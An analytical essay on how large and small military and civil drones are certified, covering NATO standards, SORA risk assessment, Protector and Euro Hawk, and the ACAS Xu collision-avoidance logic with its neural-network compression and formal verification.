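The largest change from the civil code concerns severity. For a crewed aeroplane, any crash counts as catastrophic because it is likely to kill the people on board. For a drone, severity depends on the harm to people on the ground, including the crew and mechanics. Control over the descent can therefore greatly affect how severe a failure is.

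| Severity | Worst credible outcome | Software level, single function | Software level, each of two independent parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | uncontrolled flight or crash that could kill someone | B | C |
| Hazardous | controlled forced landing that may destroy the drone, with no death expected | C | D |
| Major | emergency landing on a site chosen in advance, with no serious injury expected | D | D |
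| Minor | slight loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew | E | E |

Each kind of catastrophic failure must occur less than once in a million flight hours (10⁻⁶), and no single fault may cause one. If the technology cannot meet that limit, the applicant may instead show that all catastrophic failures together occur no more than once in 100,000 flight hours (10⁻⁵) and that the design uses well-proven methods. If that is also unachievable, the authority can decide case by case, for example by restricting where the drone flies or considering how hard it would hit the ground.

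Some arithmetic shows what the limit means for a fleet. Britain has ordered 16 Protectors. If each flew 1,000 hours a year at the 10⁻⁵ rate, the expected number of uncontrolled crashes would be

16 × 1,000 hours × 10⁻⁵ per hour = 0.16 per year,

or about one every six years. That is a ceiling and not a forecast, and many such crashes would hit nobody, since even a town is partly roofs, parks and empty roads.

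The NATO limit for a single catastrophic failure is the same as in EASA's 2015 guidance for drones. It is 10 times looser than EASA's 2025 limit for SAIL V operations and 100 times looser than its limit for SAIL VI. If Edition 2 kept the older figure, a drone could hold a NATO-standard certificate for flight over any town in Britain and still not meet what EASA would require of a civil drone in a high-risk operation over a city. Protector may well do better than the NATO limit, but the certificate alone doesn't prove that it does.

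The approval also depends on how the aircraft will fly, so the applicant must declare a design usage spectrum, the set of missions and flight conditions used in the structural and safety analyses. New missions may require a new certification, since a fatigue analysis for one pattern of flying may not hold for another, as with Daher's TBM.

### The link, the control station and the way down

CS-23 does not cover radio links or ground stations, so NATO's drafters wrote two new parts for them and added a requirement for emergency recovery.

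A single failure in the control link must not lead to a hazardous or catastrophic event. The flight manual must state the link's maximum range and delay, and the control station must monitor the link continuously. When the drone banks, its body can come between the antenna and the transmitter, so the crew must be warned before the aircraft reaches such an attitude.

When the link fails completely, an alarm must sound and a warning must appear in the control station. Meanwhile, the drone tries to reconnect by itself and follows a strategy the authority has approved in advance. The guidance recommends storing the planned route on board and showing the crew a predicted position, so they can tell air traffic control where the aircraft probably is.

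The control station counts as part of the certified system. It must provide much of what CS-23 requires in a cockpit, including stall warnings, fuel gauges and engine controls. The crew must always be able to see airspeed, altitude, heading or track, position on a map and remaining fuel. The station also needs a voice recorder and a power supply whose failure does not endanger the flight. In the French maintenance approval described in the previous section, by contrast, GA-ASI established that the station was not part of the aircraft. The same equipment can therefore fall inside one approval and outside another, which complicates any exchange of evidence about it.

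Every drone under the standard also needs an emergency recovery capability. This can be a system that ends the flight at once, a procedure that limits the danger to people below, or a combination of the two. The guidance gives the examples of flying to an unpopulated site, returning towards the transmitter to regain the link, and circling a fixed point. The capability has to work across the drone's full range of speeds and altitudes, and blowing up the aircraft in mid-air does not meet the requirement.

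A separate paragraph on engine failure requires the drone to stay controllable until it reaches a forced-landing area, with enough emergency power for the whole glide from the maximum certified altitude. With invented figures, a drone that descends from 12,000 metres at 4 metres per second needs 50 minutes of power, plus the time the crew take to notice the failure. A designer who had planned on a ten-minute battery would have to allow space and weight for a much bigger one.

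### From Reaper to Protector

GA-ASI started with the Reaper's basic design and added the features needed to meet the standard. The additions it lists include protection against lightning and fire, anti-icing systems and a damage-tolerant airframe, in which a crack or dent should not grow into a failure before an inspection finds it. The company says other large drones lack these features.

Some of them follow closely from the text of the standard. Each zone where an engine fire could start needs a detector that the crew can check in flight, and the firewall around the engine has to withstand a flame at about 1,100 °C for 15 minutes. Automatic extinguishers are not required. Ice protection is optional, though a drone without it would be grounded for much of a British winter. An applicant who wants approval for flight in icing has to provide supporting analysis and tests.

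Engineers loaded one full-size airframe to its ultimate load, the highest it has to bear without breaking, and ran a fatigue test that simulated 120,000 flight hours, or three service lives of 40,000 hours. Identical airframes can crack at very different ages, so testing one for a single service life would give little assurance about the rest of the fleet. The company also tested resistance to bird strikes and hail, and tested equipment against DO-160G, the civil standard for heat, vibration, radio interference and similar conditions.

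The software requirements probably changed the development process most. GA-ASI developed all flight-critical software to DO-178C and the associated electronics to DO-254, both civil standards. As with the A400M, the records of such a process are hard to create afterwards. The company also keeps the mission software, which runs equipment such as sensors, strictly separate from the software that flies the aircraft, so a change to the mission software should not invalidate the evidence for the flight-critical software.

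NATO's standard applies the same idea to what it calls special military modes, such as arming a weapon. A drone can have such modes and still be certified if they do not reduce safety while switched off. If a special military requirement reduces safety in use, the authority is expected to restrict the operation or, failing that, record the lower level of safety in the certificate.

### What the standard leaves out

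The clearest account of the gaps comes from Australia, which is not a NATO member but accepts Edition 3 of the standard with additions. *Certified Category UAS*, published by Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA), lists what the edition does not cover and what an applicant has to do about it. The table gives the entries that matter most here.

| Not covered by STANAG 4671 | What DASA expects |
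|---|---|
| Flight behaviour the crew cannot predict | applicant proposes requirements for approval |
| Carrying and releasing weapons | rules for crewed aircraft, adjusted for the missing pilot |
| Cyber security | rules for crewed aircraft, with protection maintained in service |
| Security of the control station and link | no set design rules, but the buyer or designer must deal with it |
| Detecting and avoiding other aircraft | applicant proposes requirements where airspace access depends on it |
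| Engines and propellers | a recognised engine or propeller code, adapted where necessary |

Learned functions fall mainly under the first entry, which the standard calls "non-deterministic flight". NATO defines flight as non-deterministic if its path is not set in advance or the crew cannot predict what the aircraft will do. A trained neural network can meet this definition even though it usually gives the same output for the same input, which a programmer would call deterministic. The standard covers a stored route for a lost link, because the crew know the route, but not the landing-site network from the first section, because nobody in the control station can tell which field it will choose.

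An applicant with such a network therefore has to write its own requirement and persuade the authority that it is sufficient. DASA limits the extra requirements to behaviour that could directly harm airworthiness, so it is valuable to separate mission software from flight software. A network that labels ships in a radar image for an analyst can stay on the mission side, where the standard requires only that it does not endanger the aircraft. If the drone starts to follow those ships automatically, the network affects the flight path, and the developers need new safety evidence even if they have not changed the network.

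GA-ASI describes only conventional development to DO-178C for Protector's flight-critical software. The British certificate is therefore good evidence that a military authority can approve a large drone to fly over towns, but it is not a precedent for approving one whose flight software was partly trained on data.

A similar gap affects security. The standard requires the control link to withstand electromagnetic interference, which its glossary defines as any disturbance, "whether intentional or not". Yet its scope excludes protection of the link against wilful interference. The sensible reading is that the airworthiness file should cover interference from a nearby radar but not from a hostile jammer, although both may have the same effects on board. DASA considers the lack of cyber rules a greater risk for drones than for crewed aircraft, because the crew sit far from the aircraft and an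 intruder who gained access to the link could control much of the aircraft.

A state has to fill this gap with its own threat assessments and tests, which it will often classify. It may therefore find it easy to share the civil-derived part of the file with other states but have to withhold the part about jamming and intrusion.

Assurance work continues after certification, for example on weapons. DASA asks designers to consider a bomb that fails to leave the wing, a weapon that arms because of corrupted data, and a link that drops while a weapon is armed. A pilot on board might feel or see that a bomb had failed to leave the wing, but a remote crew depend on sensors and the link. *Protector RG1 Completes UK Weapons Qualification Testing* (Greet, 2026) reports that GA-ASI completed qualification testing of the Paveway IV guided bomb and the Brimstone 3 missile on 18 June 2026, nearly 14 months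 after Protector's type certificate. According to a statement from GA-ASI, the American part of the programme tested whether the weapons separate safely from the aircraft. Safe separation matters for airworthiness as well as for the mission, because a bomb could strike the tail on release.

### Euro Hawk: evidence that Germany could not get

Germany tried to certify a large American drone, the Euro Hawk, before Protector existed. The Euro Hawk was a version of Northrop Grumman's high-altitude Global Hawk with German equipment for intercepting radio signals. On 13 May 2013 defence minister Thomas de Maizière approved a decision not to buy the production aircraft.

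The difficulty lay largely in the paperwork. Spatz, a member of parliament from the governing coalition, said in the statement *Euro Hawk* that documents required for German certification either did not exist in a form the American partners could present or could not leave the United States under American rules. Germany would have had to produce the evidence afterwards, at great expense and with long delays. Spatz had a political interest in defending the minister, but the account fits what happened next. Better engineering records would have solved the first problem, but American rules would still have kept some documents in the United States.

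Angelika Bauch, one of the German federal auditors who examined the ministry's handling of the problem, told a parliamentary inquiry in July 2013 that "project controls did not work" and that the ministry should have reassessed the programme in 2011, according to Shephard's *Inquiry investigates Euro Hawk failures*. The opposition politician Bettina Hagedorn likewise assumed, in a question published in the Bundestag's *Fragen gemäß Nummer 15 der Richtlinien für die Fragestunde* (2013), that officials had known of serious obstacles to a regular type certificate by the end of 2011. If so, the project continued for well over a year after officials learned of the obstacles.

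Politicians disagreed about who was to blame. In a later press release, Spatz (2013) said the auditors' report had found that the ministry's political leaders acted once they learned of the serious problems. That is compatible with Bauch's criticism, since officials can know about a problem long before a minister does. In either case, buyers have much the same reason to check, before paying for an aircraft, whether the certification evidence exists and whether the supplier may hand it over.

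GA-ASI began the MQ-9B eight months after the German decision and planned for certification from the start. Britain received a design with evidence that GA-ASI had created for certification, while Germany had tried to reconstruct a certification case for an aircraft designed under another country's system. Both aircraft were American, so American origin alone cannot have been the decisive obstacle.

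### Do other allies accept the British evidence?

Under STANAG 4671, a drone that one national authority has found compliant "should have streamlined approval" to fly in the airspace of other NATO countries that have ratified the standard. Sprenger (2025) describes this as airworthiness that transfers across the alliance.

The wording is narrower than that. It covers only the airworthiness part of the permission for visits by another country's drone. It allows for national reservations, and Britain's certification of Protector does not oblige Belgium, for example, to certify its own MQ-9Bs. DASA says NATO military authorities have accepted the standard "albeit with some reservations". Around 2021 the Australian regulator also noted that designers and authorities had not yet used the standard much, so it had no proven safety record.

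The best public evidence of acceptance is a Protector's June 2026 flight from RAF Waddington in England to RAF Akrotiri in Cyprus, reported in sUAS News' *RAF Protector Makes First European Transit* (2026). It covered more than 2,000 nautical miles in about 13.5 hours and crossed French, Italian, Maltese and Greek airspace under normal air traffic control procedures. Reapers could not routinely do this and had to use restricted routes or travel to an operation by other means.

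All four of those countries let the aircraft in, and three of them belong to NATO. A military aircraft, with or without a pilot aboard, needs permission from every state it crosses, and a government can grant it for one flight without studying 140,000 pages of data. As of December 2026, no other NATO authority appears to have announced that it has formally accepted the British findings in place of its own.

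Orders from Belgium, Canada and Poland should provide a firmer test. Each authority will have to decide which British findings it can adopt, and three differences could limit reuse:

- The national version may have different radios, sensors or weapons.
- The customer may plan missions outside the British design usage spectrum.
- The authority may want a newer edition of the standard, since Britain used Edition 2 and Australia had already moved to Edition 3 by about 2021.

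None of these should affect the bird-strike tests or most of the fatigue test if the airframe is the same and the missions are similar. The safety assessment of the control link is more likely to be affected, because it depends on each country's frequencies, ground stations and procedures. Euro Hawk's second obstacle could also recur. GA-ASI is American, so other governments will probably need American export approval to see the most detailed data, and Britain may not be free to share its copy.

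### Sharing the sky with airliners

A certificate for flight over towns addresses the danger to people on the ground. Separate approvals cover how the drone avoids other aircraft, because STANAG 4671 excludes airspace integration.

In controlled airspace, where airliners spend most of their time, controllers keep aircraft apart. A drone there needs radios, navigation equipment and a transponder that work with the air traffic control system, and its crew must respond to instructions quickly enough despite the delay in the link. International civil rules do not bind state aircraft, but DASA warns that a military drone that cannot navigate about as well as civil traffic may face restrictions and indirect routes. Protector flew through controlled airspace on its flight to Cyprus.

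Outside controlled airspace, pilots are responsible for looking out of the window for other aircraft. A drone needs a substitute, usually called detect and avoid, and DASA had not yet set design requirements for one when it wrote its guidance. DASA also cautioned against installing an airliner's collision avoidance system unchanged, because its logic may be designed for aircraft that can climb and turn in ways a slow drone cannot. The MQ-9B can carry a detect-and-avoid suite, which was part of the package the United States approved for Belgium in 2019. Approval of the avoidance logic is separate from the airframe's certificate.

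To fly an MQ-9B commercially, a company would need approval from a civil regulator, which would not automatically accept the military certificate. The regulator would also require evidence on subjects that the NATO standard excludes: noise and emissions, crew training and licensing, and the approval of the organisations that design and maintain the aircraft. It might also set stricter limits on failure rates. The structural tests and DO-178C records would be the easiest evidence to reuse, because GA-ASI produced them in a form that civil aviation engineers already know.

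Protector is becoming a routine sight over Britain. It made its first landing away from its home base on 12 May 2025, 13 days after certification, according to Shephard's *UK RAF’s Protector programme hits new milestones, more aircraft expected this year*. In November 2026, *New RAF Protector drone tracks Russian warships* (Singsit, 2026) reported the drone's first operational sorties in British airspace. The Royal Air Force had received 10 of its 16 aircraft by May 2025, and Shephard's *RAF Protector fleet grows as UK maritime surveillance role takes shape* forecasts that deliveries will continue through 2027.

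## Small drones: one civil risk method and its military version

GA-ASI says it spent more than $500 million certifying Protector. A company that builds 20 kg drones for inspecting power lines could not afford close to that, and in Europe it rarely has to, because most small civil drones never receive a type certificate. The lowest-risk flights need no advance permission. For riskier flights in what EU law calls the "specific" category, the operator usually submits a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) to the national aviation authority. The authority then approves a particular kind of flight, based only partly on the drone's design.

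JARUS, a group in which national regulators draft common drone rules, developed the method. EASA adopted version 2.5 in September 2025, and the June 2026 edition of its consolidated drone rules includes it, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ESA publishes new revision of its Easy Access Rules*. The UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* contains a British version. Both versions are meant to ensure that drones pose no more risk to uninvolved people than crewed aircraft do.

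### From population density to evidence

EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For mid-air collisions, the limit is one per ten million flight hours where pilots are mainly responsible for keeping their aircraft apart, and one per billion where air traffic controllers are. Operators follow ten steps, many of them table look-ups, to get from a description of the flight to a file of evidence, and do not have to calculate these rates.

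In this example, an electricity company wants to fly a drone along a power line through farmland. The drone weighs 20 kg, measures 2 metres across and has a top speed of 25 metres per second. It steers around obstacles with a neural network trained on camera images.

The operator first looks up the ground risk class, from 1 to 10, which depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the number of people per square kilometre below. The area assessed includes a margin for deviations that the crew can correct and a buffer where the drone should come down if they cannot. The most densely populated part determines the class. Here that part has just under 50 people per square kilometre, so the class is 4. Ten times as many people would raise it to 5. A parachute can lower the class, as can evidence that most people below are indoors. If the class is still above 7, the operation needs full certification.

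The air risk class, from a to d, reflects how often the drone is likely to meet crewed aircraft. Reserved airspace is usually class a, and low flight over farmland away from airports is normally class b. If the pilot cannot see the drone, class b also requires a basic way to detect and avoid other aircraft. The obstacle network does not provide this, because it was trained on cables and pylons, not helicopters.

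Ground class 4 and air class b together give SAIL III. The SAIL determines how well the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, on subjects such as crew training, maintenance, the radio link and bad weather. For each objective, EASA considers how much a measure reduces the risk and how good the proof is, and the weaker of the two sets the grade. A thorough measure is therefore graded low if the only proof is the operator's own statement.

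| SAIL | Who vouches for the design | Test flights that can replace some other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| I | designer | 30 hours |
| II | designer | 300 hours |
| III | designer | 3,000 hours |
| IV | EASA, in a design verification report | not feasible |
| V and VI | EASA, in a type certificate | not feasible |

The test flights must involve no loss of control. By the rule of thumb from the landing-site example (three divided by the rate), 3,000 hours of such flights show with 95 per cent confidence that the drone goes out of control less than once in 1,000 hours. SAIL IV would need about 30,000 hours.

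At SAIL III, the crew's procedures must already meet the highest of the three grades, while the safety of the drone's design need only meet the lowest. The design requirements rise quickly with the population below. If the power line crossed a village with 1,000 people per square kilometre, the ground class would be 6 and the operation SAIL V, so the drone would need a type certificate. Credit for people being indoors could lower the operation to SAIL IV.

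### Test flights and the learned function

SORA does not explain how to develop or check a neural network. *Regulatory Frameworks and Development Standards for Civilian Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Aniculaesei, 2026) finds a similar gap for drone software in general. European approvals set out how safe an operation must be, but not how to turn this into traceable, testable software requirements. EASA has extra guidance for SAIL II designs with novel features and little operating experience, and a learned obstacle-avoidance function would probably count as a novel feature.

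The 3,000 test hours are also weaker evidence for the network than for the motors, which run the whole time. If the drone meets an unexpected obstacle once every 100 hours, the test includes only 30 obstacles. If the network avoids all 30, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about one obstacle in ten. That is enough for the power line, where it would mean at most about one collision per 1,000 hours. An army that flies the drone among trees might meet an obstacle every hour, and the same evidence would then be compatible with a collision every ten hours.

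EASA's conditions for using test flights should prevent this mistake. The flights must cover all the conditions in which the operator intends to fly, with the same procedures and crew training, and the designer must confirm that any change to the drone does not invalidate the results. Retraining the network on images of woodland would presumably count as a change. A national authority may combine flight hours from several operators if their drones, procedures and training are equivalent. An army's hours could in principle be included, although few armies fly drones the way an electricity company does.

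### The same drone on a training area

Armies also fly many drones without full certification. In 2021 the European Defence Agency put out a tender for a common way to assess them. Apave Aeroservices, a losing bidder, says in *EDA released its results on Risks Assessment for military UAS* (2021) that the tender followed a working paper on flying one member state's military drones in another. *MIL-UAS-SPECIFIC* (Ducci, Senatore and colleagues, 2022), a report for the agency, sets out the method. It adapts SORA's treatment of air risk but takes its ground risk model from an earlier military tool and a Portuguese revision of that tool.

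The military method replaces SORA's ground risk table with a formula:

permitted crash rate = permitted death rate ÷ (impact area × population density)

Each state chooses the permitted death rate. Ducci and colleagues suggest the civil figure of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, but a state may relax it. For the example drone, the impact area is about 13.6 square metres, and the basic model assumes that a crash kills anyone within that area.

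Now suppose an army uses the drone for scouting on a training area with five people per square kilometre. The airspace is reserved, and beyond the fence is a village with 1,000 people per square kilometre. The permitted crash rate on the training area is

10⁻⁶ ÷ (13.6 × 10⁻⁶ × 5) = 1.5 × 10⁻² per hour,

or one crash every 68 hours. For the village, the same formula limits how often the drone may escape from the training area:

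10⁻⁶ ÷ (13.6 × 10⁻⁶ × 1,000) = 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

or once in 13,600 hours. A rather unreliable drone may therefore fly on the training area, but it needs a containment system, such as an automatic cut-off at the boundary. At the permitted crash rate, the system would have to keep the drone inside in 199 of every 200 failures.

SORA's containment rules would be more lenient about the village because they use the average population density of the surrounding land, here out to 5 km. If the flight zone is 3 km square and the village has 2,000 people, the surrounding land covers roughly 140 square kilometres and the village adds only about 14 people per square kilometre to the average. The drone would then be allowed to leave the zone up to once in 1,000 hours. The military method uses the most densely populated area nearby, so here it is more than ten times stricter.

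| Input | Power line, civil method | Training area, military method |
|---|---|---|
| People below | up to 50 per km² | 5 per km² |
| People nearby | average of the surrounding land | densest area, 1,000 per km² |
| Airspace | uncontrolled, low level | reserved |
| Permitted death rate | fixed at 10⁻⁶ per hour | chosen by the state, here 10⁻⁶ |
| Obstacles | cables and pylons | trees, walls and vehicles |
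| Jamming | outside the method | likely, needs separate tests |
| Explosives | outside the method | larger impact area |

Explosives have by far the largest effect. Unless something contains the blast, Ducci and colleagues replace the impact area with the area that fragments can reach. For a one-kilogram munition, this is about 1.26 square kilometres, some 90,000 times the impact area. Even with only five people per square kilometre, the permitted crash rate would then fall below 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The method is meant for permitted rates of 10⁻⁴ per hour or higher, and below that the drone needs full certification. To avoid full certification, an army has to clear the area or make sure a crash cannot set off the munition.

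### Why national methods differ

The estimate of how often a drone will crash comes from a checklist on 11 areas, including structure, software and the control station. The manufacturer completes it, and the national military authority verifies the answers. A score of 0 corresponds to one catastrophic failure in ten hours, and a score of 100 to one in 10,000 hours. For scores in between, the developers fitted a curve using two drone models that had known target failure rates and had been scored by two experts. Because the fit used targets rather than crash records, the result is closer to an expert's grade than to a measurement. Problems in the unit that flies the drone can also lower the score. Inadequate crew training, for example, can remove 90 per cent of the points in an affected area.

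Each state decides much of the rest, including the permitted death rate, the credit for avoiding other traffic and the estimate of how many people are indoors. These choices can mean that the same flight needs a certified drone in one country but not in another. If the scouting route crossed the village, the permitted crash rate would be 7.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is too low for the method. Portugal estimates that about 95 per cent of people are sheltered for most of a working day. Using that figure reduces the modelled risk by 29 per cent and raises the permitted rate to 1.03 × 10⁻⁴, which is just high enough. SORA gives much more credit for shelter, since one step down in ground class represents roughly a tenfold reduction in risk.

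States also differed at the start, as several already used the earlier military tool or SORA and responsibility for military airspace varies between countries. The developers tried to limit the differences by building on both methods and aligning the threshold for full certification with EASA's. For a 20 kg drone less than 1 metre across, flying over 1,500 people per square kilometre, they calculated that the military method permits a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻⁴ under SORA. These figures are close for such rough models, but the agreement holds only if the state keeps the civil death rate.

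The common method is not yet in general use. Ducci, Senatore and Marangoni produced an updated draft for validation in January 2023 (*MIL-UAS-SPECIFIC*, 2023). In October 2025, CANSO's *Unifly Consulting, formerly EuroUSC Italia, drives the European Military UAS safety* (2025) reported that states still used different methods, which raised costs for dual-use manufacturers and complicated cross-border flights. The report is about the contractor working on harmonisation, which has an interest in the problem, but the description is consistent with the freedom the method leaves to states.

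### STANAG 4703: a certificate for light military drones

For a light drone that does need a military certificate, NATO has a simpler counterpart to the standard behind Protector's approval. *Light Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements* (2014) contains the requirements of STANAG 4703, which applies to fixed-wing drones of up to 150 kg that regularly fly outside reserved airspace. Drones that would hit the ground with less than 66 joules of kinetic energy can follow looser guidelines, because an impact that weak is unlikely to kill. The example drone has about 6,250 joules at full speed.

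Small drones vary so much that the drafters did not think a conventional airworthiness code would work, so they combined conventional requirements with qualitative criteria. Under the conventional requirements, critical structure should withstand at least 1.5 times the highest load expected in service. To meet the qualitative criteria, an applicant can offer records of design reviews, descriptions of good design practice or evidence of a sound safety-management process. The essential requirements are mandatory, but an applicant can often propose a different way to meet them if it is comparably safe. This flexibility helps designers, but it may make certificates harder to transfer, because authorities can disagree more easily about whether a design process was good enough than about the result of a load test.

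The safety target covers all catastrophic failures together. It is 10⁻⁴ per flight hour for drones below 15 kg, and for heavier ones it is 0.0015 divided by the mass in kilograms:

20 kg: 0.0015 ÷ 20 = 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one in about 13,300 hours

150 kg: 0.0015 ÷ 150 = 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one in 100,000 hours

An applicant may assume ten kinds of catastrophic failure and give each a tenth of the total allowed probability. For a 150 kg drone, both the total and each share match the figures in STANAG 4671, the standard for larger drones.

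Unlike the two risk methods, this target depends on the drone's mass, not on the population below. An uncontrolled crash counts as catastrophic even on an empty moor. However, if a drone does not meet some of the requirements, an authority can still issue it a restricted certificate for sparsely populated areas.

The electricity company's evidence would fall well short of what this certificate requires, even if its drone had fixed wings. Its 3,000 test hours support a rate of 10⁻³ per hour, about 13 times the required 7.5 × 10⁻⁵. Showing the required rate by flying alone would take 40,000 hours. The software would be a bigger problem. If an error in the obstacle network could cause an uncontrolled crash, the network should meet level B under the civil software standard DO-178B or an equivalent, which again raises the problem of tracing requirements through a neural network. NATO allows a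 lower level if the authority accepts that the design justifies it, for example because a separate conventional system can take over.

Ducci and colleagues used STANAG 4703 as the main reference for their checklist, so within the military system a manufacturer can use much of the same evidence for both.

### Shared test centres

The EU is also trying to bring civil and military drone testing together. In February 2026, its Civil-Defence Drone Testing Centre Network was in a pilot phase with the European Defence Agency, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EC presents action plan to counter drone threats* (2026). The European Commission plans to turn an existing laboratory into a counter-drone testing centre that will work with the network. Testers could also use equipment for disrupting hostile drones to see how a friendly one behaves under jamming.

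Neither civil nor military authorities appear to have agreed to accept a result simply because it comes from the network. Each authority currently decides for itself. EASA requires test flights to follow principles that the authority granting permission considers adequate, and STANAG 4703 requires the applicant to satisfy the national certifying authority. A centre could serve both by agreeing on the test plan with them before the first flight. They should then accept measurements such as a parachute's descent speed or a radio link's range with little further argument.

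Test centres could be even more useful for learned functions, because they can stage encounters with obstacles instead of waiting for them to happen. If a drone avoided 3,000 varied obstacles without a collision, this would support a failure rate below one in 1,000 per obstacle. Each authority could multiply that rate by the number of obstacles it expects per hour. The upper limit would be one collision in 100,000 hours for the electricity company and one in 1,000 hours for the army. The army could use the result only if the staged obstacles included the trees, walls and lighting conditions that its drones will meet.

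### Losses in war and people at home

Armies at war constantly lose small drones to jamming, gunfire and faults, but keep flying them. A method that may require thousands of hours without a loss of control can seem irrelevant to these armies.

But both SORA and its military version count only deaths among people who are not taking part as harm, not the loss of the drone. The military formula already allows frequent crashes over empty ground, with a limit of one every 68 hours on the training area. An army can therefore accept heavy losses of aircraft without changing the safety target.

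The objection is stronger when people remain under the flight path. A scouting drone might warn a village of an attack and save far more lives than it endangers, but SORA doesn't account for that benefit. Under the military method, a government can openly accept this risk by raising the permitted death rate.

In peacetime this justification mostly no longer applies. People living beside a training area face the same danger from a falling 20 kg drone whether it belongs to the army or the electricity company. Ducci and colleagues mention 10⁻⁴ deaths per hour as a reference for drones comparable to the smallest light aeroplanes. An army flying 10,000 hours a year over inhabited land could expect up to one death a year at that limit, and up to one a century at 10⁻⁶. Training does not seem to justify the higher figure, so the civil rate is the better default at home.

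A drone with a good war record would still need a new assessment before flying near that village in peacetime. Its flight hours could help if the army had recorded them and could separate technical failures from losses to the enemy. Otherwise, the record would show that the drone was useful in combat but give little idea of how often it crashes because of a technical failure.

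## ACAS Xu: one collision avoidance system for civil and military drones

Most of the evidence described so far concerns the safety of people on the ground. A drone that flies among crewed aircraft also has to avoid hitting them, and Protector's type certificate does not cover that. Civil and military authorities could probably share evidence most easily for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, because its core is a calculation that either of them can repeat.

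The Federal Aviation Administration sponsors the wider ACAS X programme, which aims to replace TCAS, the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Defence researchers also took part, including Michael Owen, one of the engineers behind the early work on ACAS Xu, who was at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which the US Department of Defense funds. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that ACAS Xu flew in 2014 on Ikhana, NASA's civil version of the Reaper.

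EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics, published the requirements for ACAS Xu as *ED-275 Vol. I* (2020). RTCA, its American counterpart, calls the same standard DO-386. The two bodies met in September 2020 to approve it, according to the agenda in RTCA (2021).

The standardised system uses lookup tables, not neural networks. Stroeve and Kroon (2025), in *Including intent in detect-and-avoid systems for remotely piloted aircraft systems*, give the tables' total size as 5 GB. The well-known "ACAS Xu networks" are experimental compressions of an earlier table, so a proof about them does not cover equipment built to the standard.

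### How the system chooses a turn

ACAS Xu can advise both vertical and horizontal manoeuvres. Its horizontal part describes an encounter with seven numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Each second it picks one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second.

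The designers modelled the encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next situation depends only on the current situation and the chosen action. They assigned a large penalty to a near-collision and a small one to an unnecessary manoeuvre. Dynamic programming then works backwards from the end of the encounter to compute the expected penalty for every action in every situation.

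A small example with invented numbers shows the method. A drone and another aircraft are approaching head-on at the same height, with two decisions left before they pass. The gap between their paths is 0, 1 or 2 steps, and passing with a gap of 0 carries a penalty of 1,000. Turning carries a penalty of 90 and has an 80% chance of widening the gap by one step; otherwise the gap stays the same. Carrying on has no penalty, but the gap may still change. A gap of 1 has a 10% chance of shrinking and a 10% chance of growing, and a gap of 0 has a 20% chance of growing.

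At the last decision, with a gap of 0, carrying on costs 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 on average, while turning costs 90 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 290. With a gap of 1, the costs are 100 and 90. The drone should turn in both cases, so 290 and 90 become the future costs for the decision before. With a gap of 1 and two decisions left, the calculation is

carry on: 0.1 × 290 + 0.8 × 90 + 0.1 × 0 = 101

turn: 90 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 0 = 108

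and the drone should wait.

| Gap | Decisions left | Carry on | Turn | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 800 | 290 | turn |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 90 | turn |
| 0 | 2 | 250 | 220 | turn |
| 1 | 2 | 101 | 108 | carry on |

The result depends on the penalty the designers assign to a needless turn. If that penalty were 60, the drone would also turn early when the gap is 1, because the total penalty would be 72 for turning early and 74 for not doing so.

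The better action also depends on what the sensors show. Suppose two decisions are left and the sensors give a 70 per cent chance that the gap is 1 and a 30 per cent chance that it is 0. Carrying on then has an average score of 0.7 × 101 + 0.3 × 250 ≈ 146, and turning has one of 0.7 × 108 + 0.3 × 220 ≈ 142. Lower scores are better, so the drone should turn. ACAS Xu handles sensor error the same way, by averaging the scores over several weighted guesses about the true situation. With several intruders, it can add up the scores for each intruder or use only the worst score.

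### Why researchers turned to neural networks

Julian and colleagues worked with a table of 120 million situations, with five scores for each. It took up more than 2 GB, even after engineers had thinned it by a factor of 180. Certified aircraft computers often have much less memory, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. The team thought a version below 120 MB would fit.

A neural network with about 600,000 parameters approximated the table's scores in 2.4 MB. After ordinary training, it matched only 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turn advisories, because the scores of the best and second-best actions are often close and a small error can swap their order. The team increased the penalty for errors that could change the ranking, which raised this to 90 to 94 per cent. The single network was also 50 times slower than the table, so they replaced it with 45 small ones, each for one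 combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation.

They then simulated 10 million encounters.

| Logic | Near-collisions per 10 million encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversed turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1,472 | 67% | 2.7% |
| First set of 45 networks | 1,846 | 57% | 4.8% |
| Final set of 45 networks | 1,451 | 65% | 3.1% |

The final networks did about as well as the table. The difference of 21 near-collisions may be due to chance, so it only weakly supports the team's view that the networks improve safety. However, a smooth function could plausibly do better than a table that rounds to the nearest stored situation.

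### What verification proved about the networks

Even ten million simulated encounters leave some possible inputs untested. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a way to prove statements about every input in a region. Each of the 45 networks it examined had 300 units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Each unit can be in either of these two cases, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check one by one. The Reluplex algorithm treats the network as a set of linear equations and considers a unit's two cases separately only when it has to.

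The researchers checked ten properties. A property held if the algorithm showed that no input in the region could violate it.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "clear of conflict" scores well enough for a distant, much slower intruder | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2: "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice for such an intruder | 36 | proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
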